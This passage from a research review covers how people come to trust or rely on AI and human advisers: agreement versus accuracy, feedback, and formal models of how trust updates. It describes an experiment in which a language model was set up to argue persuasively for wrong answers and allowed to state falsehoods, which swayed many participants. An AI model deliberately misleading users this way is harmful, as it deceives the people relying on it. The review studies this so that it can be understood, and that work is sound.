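| Inaccurate, disagreeable | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate but agreeable adviser agreed with participants slightly more often when they were wrong (83%) than when they were right (79%), so her agreement was weak evidence of a mistake.

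Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no apparent effect on the ratings. Accuracy did have a little influence on their answers. Participants moved their answers further towards the agreeable advisers, but also, by a smaller margin, towards the accurate ones (p = 0.05).

Pescetelli and Yeung ran simple scoring rules over the participants' sequences of answers and advice to see how anyone could detect an adviser's accuracy without feedback. A "consensus" rule counts an adviser as right whenever she agrees with the participant. A "confidence" rule also counts agreement in her favour, but gives it more weight when the participant is surer. People tend to be surer when they are right, and an accurate adviser agrees with them mostly on those rounds. The confidence rule could therefore distinguish accurate from inaccurate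 advisers who agreed equally often, while the consensus rule barely could.

The participants' answers match the confidence rule better, but their trust ratings look more like the consensus rule. Pescetelli and Yeung did not fit either rule to the participants' behaviour, and they do not present the rules as a description of how people think. However, the experiment shows that someone can use an adviser's accuracy to some extent without being able to report it in a questionnaire.

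### Three models with the same accuracy

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked whether agreement has the same effect when the adviser is a machine-learning model. They recruited 301 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants read 22 facts about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They never learned whether they or the model had been right.

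The first 20 cases were ones that people feel sure about. In a pilot study, at least 80% of people had given the same answer to each, and that majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. Lu and Yin then constructed three models, each right in exactly 14 of the 20 cases:

- The high-agreement model gave the majority's answer every time, including its six mistakes.
- The medium-agreement model matched the majority in 70% of cases. It corrected three of the majority's mistakes and made three new ones.
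- The low-agreement model matched the majority in 40% of cases. It corrected all six of the majority's mistakes and made six new ones.

Each participant worked with one model. Since individuals don't always think like the majority, their initial agreement with the three models was 90%, 67% and 45%. Everyone then judged ten more cases, chosen because people feel unsure about them. On these, all three models gave the same recommendations, so any difference in reliance had to come from the first 20 cases.

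Participants who had worked with the high-agreement model followed its later recommendations more than those who had worked with the low-agreement model. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation in the agreement fraction and half a standard deviation in the switch fraction. Agreement increased reliance on wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Participants also rated the high-agreement model as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable, and said they trusted it more.

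All three models deserved the same trust, but participants relied most on the high-agreement model, which was the least useful. It could never help a person who thinks like the majority correct her mistakes, because it was wrong whenever she was. The low-agreement model was right in every case she got wrong.

They also applied the impression they had formed on cases they felt sure about to cases they found hard. Lu and Yin warn that this is risky if a model performs well on one kind of case and badly on another. For example, a doctor could come to trust a machine because it agrees with her about obvious tumours, then follow its judgement on faint shadows, where it may be much worse.

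### When participants learn the machine's accuracy

In their second experiment, Lu and Yin gave 466 new participants the same cases, but told them after the first 20 how accurate the model had been, which was either 50% or 80%. The model had matched the majority in either 50% or 80% of the cases.

The accuracy figure changed later reliance by 0.39 standard deviations in the agreement fraction and 0.32 in the switch fraction. The level of agreement had no significant effect of its own. Among participants who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often seemed to switch to its answers slightly less, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

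Lu and Yin suggest that these participants were also learning about their own ability. Someone who has often disagreed with a model, and then hears that it was right 80% of the time, may conclude that she is bad at the task and should defer. Solving the agreement formula for the user's accuracy instead of the machine's supports this reasoning.

If the user's and the machine's errors were independent, a machine accuracy of 80% and agreement of 50% would imply that the user was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Agreement of 80% would imply that she was always right and had no reason to defer to anyone. Both conclusions would have been wrong here, since the majority was right in 70% of the cases under either model. The errors were not independent because Lu and Yin had arranged them by hand.

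Among participants who saw the 80% figure, those with higher agreement still rated the model as more competent, reliable and understandable, but they didn't follow it more. When users know a model's accuracy, more agreement can improve their opinion of both the model and themselves, and these changes have opposite effects on how much they rely on it.

### How sure the user was

Lu and Yin's third experiment tested whether agreement and disagreement matter more when users are surer of their own answers, as Bayes' rule predicts. The 402 participants again received no feedback. For all of them, the model agreed with the majority in 8 of 12 cases. The experiment varied whether six of the eight agreements fell on cases that people feel sure or unsure about, and did the same with the four disagreements.

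The results only partly matched the prediction. Confident disagreements lowered reliance by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but made no detectable difference among people who had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about. Confident agreement raised reliance weakly, if at all (p = 0.094 for the switch fraction), and only when the disagreements were on cases people felt unsure about.

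Participants' estimates of their own accuracy help explain the pattern. Those who had agreed with the model on hard cases rated both the model and themselves lower, and their reliance on the model tracked the gap between the two ratings. Lu and Yin see a danger in this, because people who doubt their own ability may not be alarmed when the model's answers contradict theirs on the few points they are sure of.

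This experiment's results are less certain than those of the other two. Despite the design, participants in some groups agreed with the model more often than those in others, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it in at most eight cases. Selecting participants by their answers can undo the benefit of assigning them at random. The results for human advisers were clearer. Lu and Yin report that Pescetelli and Yeung found that people trusted an adviser more, and took more of her advice, when she mostly agreed with them on answers they were confident about.

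### Naive realism and false consensus

Lu and Yin connect these findings with two ideas from social psychology. Naive realism is the tendency to assume that one sees the world objectively and that anyone who disagrees is uninformed or biased. A doctor who thinks like this would count every disagreement as the machine's mistake. The false consensus effect is the tendency to expect others to share one's opinions. If she expects any competent reader of scans to see what she sees, she will think a machine is competent when it misses the same things she does.

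Some false consensus is reasonable because, as Pescetelli and Yeung note, a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think, especially if it is the only one she knows. Overconfidence could also produce much of the same behaviour, since a user who overrates her own accuracy will underrate the machine's.

If people use agreement only as a substitute for missing feedback, it should stop mattering once they get feedback. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, agreement did stop affecting reliance. But Pescetelli and Yeung's participants still gave higher trust ratings to agreeable advisers than to equally accurate disagreeable ones, even when they heard a tone after every wrong final answer. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest this is due to confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that supports one's view. Naive realism would also fit that result, but it fits Lu and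 Yin's third experiment less well, because a naive realist should always count confident disagreements against the machine, and many participants did not.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In all these experiments the adviser gave an answer without any reasons, but chatbots also argue for their answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can tell a good assistant from a bad one by talking to it. Participants first answered 30 difficult two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

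In most conditions the adviser was a language model told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people it persuaded. In some conditions participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

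The first experiment had 123 participants, the second 128 and the third 420. The fourth had 386, of whom 263 received advice and the rest gave it.

| Experiment and adviser | Right answers revealed? | Won over by adviser that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
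| 3: AI conversation | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The figures for the first two experiments are high partly because the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants in the first experiment would have changed their answer by chance. The third experiment was a much harder test of the adviser because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3% of those answers would have changed by chance.

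With feedback, participants in the third experiment followed an assistant with a perfect record far more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 48% of participants gave up a correct answer on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four, compared with 38% for the assistant that had always been right. That difference could easily be due to chance. The second experiment gave the same result for questions on which people felt unsure.

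The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. A perfect record helped the AI a lot but barely helped the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often knew too little to explain even a right answer well, so their explanations reduced the credit they got for being right.

### Why agreement did not protect these users

Participants could not have worked out from the first four questions whether their assistant was always right or always wrong by counting how often it agreed with them, even if they weighted each agreement by their confidence. The researchers chose these questions so that each participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right assistant therefore agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the two incorrect ones, while the always-wrong assistant did the opposite.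 Either way, the participant saw two agreements and two disagreements, all on answers they felt sure about.

These results show how well people can judge an assistant when its rate of agreement carries no information. They therefore don't contradict Lu and Yin's first experiment, in which agreement varied and people responded to it.

Choosing questions at random would hardly have helped participants tell an always-right assistant from an always-wrong one. The questions were deliberately hard, and participants in the first two experiments answered only 49% of them correctly, so an always-right assistant would agree with a participant 49% of the time and an always-wrong one 51% of the time. Confidence was a poor guide too, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On those answers, the two assistants would agree with a participant 55% and 45% of the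 time, and the participant would need about 270 such questions to identify the assistant correctly 95% of the time. A doctor who is right in 80% of cases could tell the two kinds of machine apart much more easily, because an always-right machine would agree with her in 80% of cases and an always-wrong one in 20%.

Conversation made the assistant more persuasive. In the third experiment, it persuaded 42% of participants when it talked with them and 17% when it gave only a one-line hint. But conversation doesn't explain why people failed to tell good assistants from bad ones. Without feedback, participants who saw only hints also followed the always-wrong assistant about as often as the always-right one.

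Persuasion may do harm by changing an assistant's record of agreement. During the first four questions of the third experiment, assistants arguing for a false answer persuaded 48% of the participants who disagreed with them and had no feedback. At that rate, an always-wrong assistant that started with two disagreements would end with about one. A user who remembers only how each conversation ended would count the agreement she was talked into in the assistant's favor.

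The form of the advice also affects how well people can judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues recount that Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people could do this when the advice was a number, such as the year of a historical event. Someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US constitution can still tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 knows little about it. A choice between two options reveals much less about what the adviser knows, and a good talker can make either option sound plausible.

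The 48% figure comes from an assistant that Jones and colleagues set up to mislead people, instructing it to be as persuasive as possible and allowing it to state falsehoods. The participants were students, had no money at stake and held only five short conversations. If an assistant made mistakes without being set up to mislead, people might notice them more easily, or the assistant might at least express doubt.

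### Changing one's mind about the case

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how a single AI recommendation changes a user's belief about the case in front of her. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is here the unknown way the AI produces its advice.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. Participants gave the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise the probability. They received no feedback between rounds. The study collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

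In 79% of the pairs the belief did not change at all. On average, how far it moved depended on where it started:

- When the AI confirmed a firm belief, almost nothing happened. People who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 moved by less than one percentage point when the AI agreed.
- When the AI contradicted a firm belief, people moved a long way. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less started from an average of 2.5% and ended at 31.8%.
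- When the AI contradicted a belief close to 50%, people moved by only about 8 points.

Bayes' rule predicts nearly the reverse. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors were independent of the participant's, that recommendation should raise the participant's belief that someone is over 21 from 45% to 69%, but from 2.5% to only about 7%.

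Kovach and colleagues fitted three models to the data. The quasi-Bayesian model keeps the form of Bayes' rule but lets people give too much or too little weight to each part:

new odds = *e*^*α* × (old odds)^*β*₂ × (likelihood ratio)^*β*₁

With *α* = 0 and both *β*s equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. The best fit had *β*₁ = 0.51, *β*₂ = 0.78 and *α* = 0.14, so people gave the AI's advice about half the weight it would have under Bayes' rule.

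The contraction rule moves every belief part of the way towards a fixed value that represents the recommendation:

new belief = *ε* × old belief + (1 − *ε*) × *ρ*

For "over 21", the fitted value of *ρ* was 85% and the weight *ε* on the old belief was 0.70. For "under 21", they were 14% and 0.77.

Weighted inertial updating treats the recommendation as a claim about which side of 50% the belief should be on. A user who is already on that side changes nothing. Otherwise she moves part of the way to 50%:

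new belief = *w* × old belief + (1 − *w*) × 50%

The fitted *w* was 0.44. With these values, the rules give the following beliefs that the person is over 21:

| Belief before | AI recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Bayes' rule | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | over 21 | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 97.6% | under 21 | 78% | 91% | 91% | 78% | 71% |
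| 95% | over 21 | almost unchanged | 98% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

Any rule that multiplies odds has trouble accounting for the first row, because a belief close to zero stays close to zero. The quasi-Bayesian model captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's average responses, while inertial updating and the contraction rule each captured 91%. Inertial updating used one fitted number and the contraction rule used four. For individual participants, however, the quasi-Bayesian model made the best predictions in 38% of cases, the contraction rule in 34% and inertial updating in 28%.

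The large moves may have happened because a contradiction makes people reconsider their first impression, a possibility Kovach and colleagues mention. Reconsidering could be sensible, since participants' first judgments fell on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI, so many of the firmest beliefs were probably too firm. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was, overall and for each age group, hardly changed how they responded.

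### Changing one's mind about the machine

A single recommendation can move a person towards the AI's answer while lowering their trust in the AI, so a large move towards its answer does not necessarily show trust. When the AI disagreed with the doctor who was 90% sure about a biopsy, she should, by Bayes' rule, have moved towards its answer but also trusted it less.

Kovach and colleagues saw no change over the 160 rounds in how people updated in response to the machine. If people held contradictions against it, they should have responded less as the contradictions added up. After a participant had apparently dismissed a piece of advice as wrong, the next recommendation moved her slightly less, but this difference nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

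At the end of the study, participants who had been given no accuracy information estimated that the AI had been right 67% of the time on average. It had actually been right 76% of the time and had matched participants' first judgments in 62.5% of cases. People who mistake agreement for accuracy would underestimate the AI in this way. But participants who had read that the AI was about 76% accurate gave an average estimate of 68%, so agreement is probably not the whole explanation. Lu and Yin varied the level of agreement, but everyone in this study saw the same AI, so the study cannot measure the effect of agreement on trust.

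Jones and colleagues found a sharper split between the two kinds of belief. In the third experiment's no-feedback conversations, assistants arguing for a true answer to one of the first four questions persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed, compared with 48% for those arguing for a false one. Many participants therefore resisted false arguments, yet they followed the always-wrong assistant on the last question as readily as others followed the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

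Participants' ratings sometimes reflected an assistant's accuracy when their behaviour did not. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the assistant had been wrong. The always-right assistant averaged 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, although about nine in ten people followed each assistant on the last question. Pescetelli and Yeung found the opposite pattern. Their participants' answers reflected the advisers' accuracy, but their ratings did not. Measuring only trust or only reliance can therefore miss an effect of accuracy.

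### Professionals

Most of these participants were students or online workers, and Lu and Yin caution that experts making high-stakes decisions may behave differently. Experts usually have better grounds for confidence, so an AI's agreement with them would be stronger evidence of its quality. They may also find it harder to accept that they were wrong when the AI disagrees with them.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied professional radiologists who received an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. On average, the estimates did not improve their performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs of the pattern from their own experiment, in that when the AI was fairly certain, radiologists changed their assessments more if it contradicted a firm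 opinion than if they had been undecided. This evidence concerns what radiologists believed about the patient, and a radiologist who revises a diagnosis after the AI contradicts her may still think less of the AI for it.

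## How trust follows observed successes and failures

A user who learns whether each recommendation was right can judge the machine by its results instead of by how often it agrees with her. Jones and colleagues found that people needed such feedback to tell a good assistant from a bad one. It can also make them rely more on a good one. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, ran two experiments with 1,511 people in all. Participants estimated the chance that two speed daters would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

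weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

The weight a participant gives the AI is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt its estimate. Participants who learned the true outcome after each case gave the AI more weight, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations of how the AI reached its estimates had a smaller and less consistent effect. The outcomes gave participants two reasons to rely on the AI more, because it was more accurate than people on average and they could also see their own mistakes. But their final estimates improved only modestly.

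### Two ways of learning from results

Suppose a laboratory tests every patient in the doctor's clinic, so she finds out whether each recommendation was right. At first, she expects the machine to be right 80% of the time.

The Beta–Bernoulli model treats this expectation as if it came from earlier cases. It assumes that the machine has a fixed but unknown accuracy, and it describes the doctor's uncertainty about that accuracy by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Her starting belief has a mean *p* and a strength *S*, the number of earlier cases it is worth. After *c* correct and *f* wrong recommendations,

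expected accuracy = (*Sp* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

If a user's prior has a mean of 0.8 and a strength of 10, she starts as if she had already seen the aid succeed eight times and fail twice. One more success raises her estimate of its accuracy to 9/11, or 0.82, and one failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. These updates follow Bayes' rule, assuming the aid's accuracy never changes.

A fixed-rate error-correction rule doesn't count cases. It moves the belief a constant fraction of the way towards the latest result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

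new belief = old belief + rate × (result − old belief)

At a rate of 0.2, a success raises the doctor's belief from 0.80 to 0.84 and a failure lowers it to 0.64. Here are both models over ten patients:

| Patient | Recommendation | Beta–Bernoulli belief | Error-correction belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | right | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 2 | right | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 3 | right | 0.85 | 0.90 |
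| 4 | wrong | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 5 | right | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 6 | right | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 7 | right | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 8 | right | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 9 | right | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In both models, failures lower the doctor's belief more than successes raise it because she expects success and is more surprised by failure, although neither model is biased against the machine. At a belief of 0.8, the gap between result and belief is 0.8 after a failure and 0.2 after a success, so the failure moves her belief four times as far. At 0.5 the two would move it equally, and below 0.5 a success would move it more. Finding that trust falls faster than it rises therefore does not by itself show that people treat machines unfairly.

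The models differ in how much a long, good record limits the effect of a new failure. Under Beta–Bernoulli updating, each new case has less influence as cases accumulate. The failure with patient 4 lowers the doctor's belief by 6 percentage points, and the one with patient 10 lowers it by only 4. If her belief were 80% and carried the weight of 1,000 cases, another failure would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. Under the error-correction rule, a failure at a belief of 80% always lowers it by 16 points, whether she has used the machine for a day or for ten years.

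Under error correction, trust also depends on the order of results. The doctor's trust would have ended at 0.92 if both failures had come first, and at 0.62 if both had come last. The Beta–Bernoulli model gives 0.80 regardless of order.

Forgetting old cases is sensible if the machine can change. Suppose the doctor believes the machine is 90% accurate, and this belief carries the weight of 100 cases, when a software update cuts the accuracy to 60%. After 20 more patients with 12 correct recommendations, the Beta–Bernoulli estimate is still 85%, while the error-correction belief will on average have fallen to about 60%. But even if the machine's accuracy stays at 80%, the error-correction belief never settles and typically fluctuates by about 13 points above or below that level.

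### When failures count for more

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. High expectations could explain part of it, because someone who expects a nearly perfect algorithm has to lower that estimate after seeing mistakes. But high expectations don't explain why people would then prefer a human who made larger mistakes. To prefer the human, people must judge the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than the human's, or believe that the human will improve.

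Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, allow for harsher judgment by giving successes and failures separate weights. Their model keeps two running totals, *α* for good experiences and *β* for bad ones. A success adds *w*ₛ to *α*, a failure adds *w*_f to *β*, and

trust = *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

With both weights equal to 1, this is the Beta–Bernoulli model. If failures count double, the doctor who starts with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2 still rises to 0.82 after a success but falls to 0.67 (8/12) after a failure. A failure would then change her trust more than a success whenever her trust was above about 0.35, rather than 0.50.

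Experience doesn't remove this effect. For a machine that is right in a share *r* of cases, trust settles at

*r* *w*ₛ ÷ (*r* *w*ₛ + (1−*r*) *w*_f)

If failures count double, trust in a machine with 80% accuracy settles at 67%, and trust in one with 90% accuracy settles at 82%. Trust fluctuates around the same levels under an error-correction rule whose rate is twice as high for failures. The 67% figure is too low as an estimate of accuracy, and the doctor would only grow surer of it as the cases accumulated. It could still be a reasonable answer to "how much do you trust this machine?", because a failure may do her more harm than a success does good.

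Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials in a session of about an hour. For most participants, the model fit best with a larger weight on failures than on successes. Because the model already accounts for what each person expected, this is better evidence of extra weight on failures than a simple comparison of how much trust rose after successes and fell after failures.

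Guo and Yang's model used each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that to predict the rest, with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's older time-series model, in which a failure has the same effect early or late, had an error of 0.101. Guo and Yang attribute the difference partly to the fact that most people's ratings swung at first and then steadied, as expected if each new case counts for less as the record grows.

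The model fitted some participants badly. Guo and Yang sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed as the model predicted, "oscillators", whose trust kept rising and falling, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however the detector performed. Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout. An average over all 39 participants would not describe any of these groups well.

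Users also hear about a machine from others. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams. In this model, a person who learns how much a teammate trusts a robot compares that trust with her own and adjusts her own. The model assumes that teammates report their trust honestly and as a single number.

### Trust as a hidden state

Guo and Yang's participants reported their trust about every half minute, which few people would tolerate at work. Researchers can instead use hidden-state models to infer trust from behaviour. In these models, a user is in a state of trust that nobody can observe. The aid's successes and failures move her between states, and her state affects what she does.

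Suppose the doctor is in either a high-trust state, in which she accepts 90% of recommendations, or a low-trust state, in which she accepts 40%. An observer initially thinks the two states are equally likely. When she accepts a recommendation, the observer's probability that she is in the high-trust state rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, by Bayes' rule. The recommendation then turns out to be wrong. If a failure moves her from high to low trust 30% of the time and from low to high trust 5% of the time, the probability of high trust returns to about 50% (0.69 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.05).

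*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) applies this idea to people who supervise a robot and occasionally take over its controls. Xu and Gregory Dudek developed a model called OPTIMo, which estimates a supervisor's trust from moment to moment based on the robot's performance and the supervisor's interventions. It learns separate settings for each person. Xu also built robots that try to restore the supervisor's trust when the estimate falls. OPTIMo had the largest error, 0.139, in Guo and Yang's comparison, but they had removed the interventions from it so that all the models used the same information. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well the full model works.

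Li, Lu and Yin (*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 2023) used a hidden Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and recent events. They had 245 people guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right in 15 of 20 cases. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one.

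The model gives the probabilities that a person starts in each trust state, moves between states after each result, and accepts the advice in each state. It fitted best with three states. The model predicted individual decisions better than several machine-learning methods and a model that assumes people weigh costs and benefits. The previous result can affect both the trust state and the decision, and removing either effect made the predictions significantly worse. A failure may therefore make people warier of the next recommendation in a way that a slow-moving level of trust doesn't capture.

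In the fitted model, successes mostly prevented trust from falling. Participants in the high-trust state who had accepted a recommendation were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the recommendation was right than if it was wrong. Correct advice slightly raised the overall chance of moving to a higher-trust state, but only when participants had rejected it. Higher penalties made participants 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to stay in their current state.

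Low-trust participants who had accepted a recommendation were 23 percentage points less likely to move to medium trust after a correct recommendation than after a wrong one, which is hard to explain as learning. Li and colleagues named the states "low", "medium" and "high" according to how often people in them accepted advice, and did not ask anyone about trust. Participants also did not give an answer before seeing the advice, so the states may partly reflect how often people happened to agree with the AI.

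Asking people whether they trust an AI doesn't settle how they will act. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* by Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), 360 people sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous ones and could hand any decision to an AI without seeing its answer. Many who said they trusted the AI did not hand decisions to it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants judge each case alone, see the AI's prediction and make a final decision, then learn the correct answer and rate their trust from 0 to 10. With such data, a model can distinguish cases where participants already agreed with the AI from cases where they changed their answer after seeing its prediction, and can treat stated trust separately from both.

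### What the user expected

Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, asked people to detect deepfakes, realistic fakes made by AI. Advice from an AI helped equally whether people received it with the case or after making a first judgment. Computer modelling of the answers indicated that people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on their changing level of trust in it, which depended on how capable they expected it to be.

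Under the error-correction rule, the effect of a success or failure depends on what the user expected. With a learning rate of 0.2, a failure lowers trust by 19 percentage points for a user who expected 95% accuracy, but by only 12 for one who expected 60%. A success raises trust by 1 point for the first user and 8 for the second. If a manufacturer advertises a machine as nearly perfect, users' trust will therefore fall sharply after a failure and rise little after a success.

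A user may also expect the machine to do better on some cases than on others. If the doctor expects it to read clear scans correctly 95% of the time and blurred ones 60% of the time, a mistake on a clear scan should surprise her more. Simple versions of both models leave this out because they represent the user as having a single belief about all cases. She could keep a separate belief for each kind of scan, but then each belief would be based on fewer results.

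Cooper and colleagues' finding does not distinguish between the two simple models. In both, the user's response to each result depends on how that result compares with what the user expected. The models differ only in whether this response shrinks as the record grows.

### When reported beliefs do not move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju gave these models a harder test in *The Belief Update Gate*, published in August 2026. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked with an AI on ten grammar cases, ten travel planning cases and ten questions about pictures. In every case, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future, giving 7,200 ratings in total.

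The benchmark was the Beta–Bernoulli model. The experimenters measured the strength of each person's starting belief by asking in advance what they would believe after one success or one failure. Someone who starts at 80% and says a failure would lower this to 73% has a strength of about 10. When the answers gave no usable figure, the experimenters mostly assumed 10.

People's reported belief did not change after 67.3% of the results. The researchers compared how far reports moved with how far they should have moved under the benchmark. A slope of 1 would mean that people moved as far as the benchmark, and a slope of 0 would mean that they ignored the results. The slope was 0.494 over all reports, 0.682 without the runs of ten cases best described as flat, and 0.949 among only the reports that moved. The low overall slope therefore seems to reflect the many unchanged reports more than people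 learning half as much as they should from every result.

The last figure leaves out reports that didn't change, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start to learn. Suppose the benchmark calls for five rises of 2 points, and a participant waits and then moves the slider once, by 10. Her total change matches the benchmark's, but the figure includes only that one move, which is five times the benchmark's step for that case.

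A person's belief can also change while their report stays the same. The Beta–Bernoulli column in the table of ten patients changes after every result but stays between 0.78 and 0.85. If the doctor followed that model exactly and rounded her answers to the nearest 10%, she would report 80% all eleven times. People may also leave a slider alone because they are tired or because a small correction doesn't seem worth the effort.

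Rounding can't fully explain why some participants' reports never moved in 30 cases. These participants ended each task about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else, and rounding to the nearest 10% produces an error of at most 5 points. They may have ignored the results, held very firm opinions from the start, or stopped answering the question carefully. The reports alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The steadying ratings in Guo and Yang's experiment are similarly hard to interpret, since people who have to rate their trust 100 times in an hour may stop moving the slider.

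When participants changed their reports, the changes broadly fit the idea of error correction. Participants were more likely to change a report when the result was further from what they had expected. When they did, they moved it by an estimated 0.19 of the gap between the result and their belief, close to the rate of 0.2 used for the doctor. They were somewhat more likely to change a report after a failure than after an equally surprising success. Failures may have carried extra weight, or people already near the top of the scale may have had no room to go higher.

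Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 rules for how trust changes to 656 runs of ten cases. "No change" fitted best in 36% of runs, and error correction with separate rates for good and bad news fitted best in 26%. To check these labels, they simulated people who followed a known rule and tried to identify the rule from ten cases. They correctly identified "no change" 60% of the time, the two-rate rule 40% of the time, and several others at most 16% of the time, so ten results are too few to tell which rule a particular person follows.

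### The timing and seriousness of a mistake

A late failure should lower trust more than an early one under error correction, but not under Beta–Bernoulli updating. For a user whose trust starts at 0.80 and a machine that makes one mistake in 14 cases, error correction with a learning rate of 0.2 gives a final trust of 0.98 if the mistake comes first and 0.79 if it comes last. Beta–Bernoulli updating with a prior strength of 10 gives 0.875 in both cases.

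Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators looking for security risks, or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one. Other people had already judged some of the false alarms serious and others minor. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

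Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, a much smaller gap than the error-correction rule predicts at a rate of 0.2. Seriousness mattered more when the mistake came late, with trust averaging 2.72 after a serious final mistake and 3.35 after a minor one. In the military setting, a serious final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. The drop in the social media setting was 0.55 points, which could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. When they left out the participants who saw no mistake, the evidence that timing mattered more for serious mistakes weakened (p = 0.08).

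Neither simple model accounts for how serious a mistake is, because both record every mistake as a 0. Guo and Yang's model could do so by giving serious failures a larger weight. One participant explained the reaction by saying, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This person may have judged the AI's accuracy correctly. A military operator may reasonably want to know how bad the AI's mistakes can be as well as how often it makes them.

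With only one rating, the experiment can't show whether trust would have recovered from a late mistake over the next ten images. Some participants who saw the mistake at the start described such a recovery, especially on social media. Earlier experiments with robots had conflicting results. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a failure at the end damaged trust the most, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which serious mistakes did more damage at the beginning.

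### From one session to several

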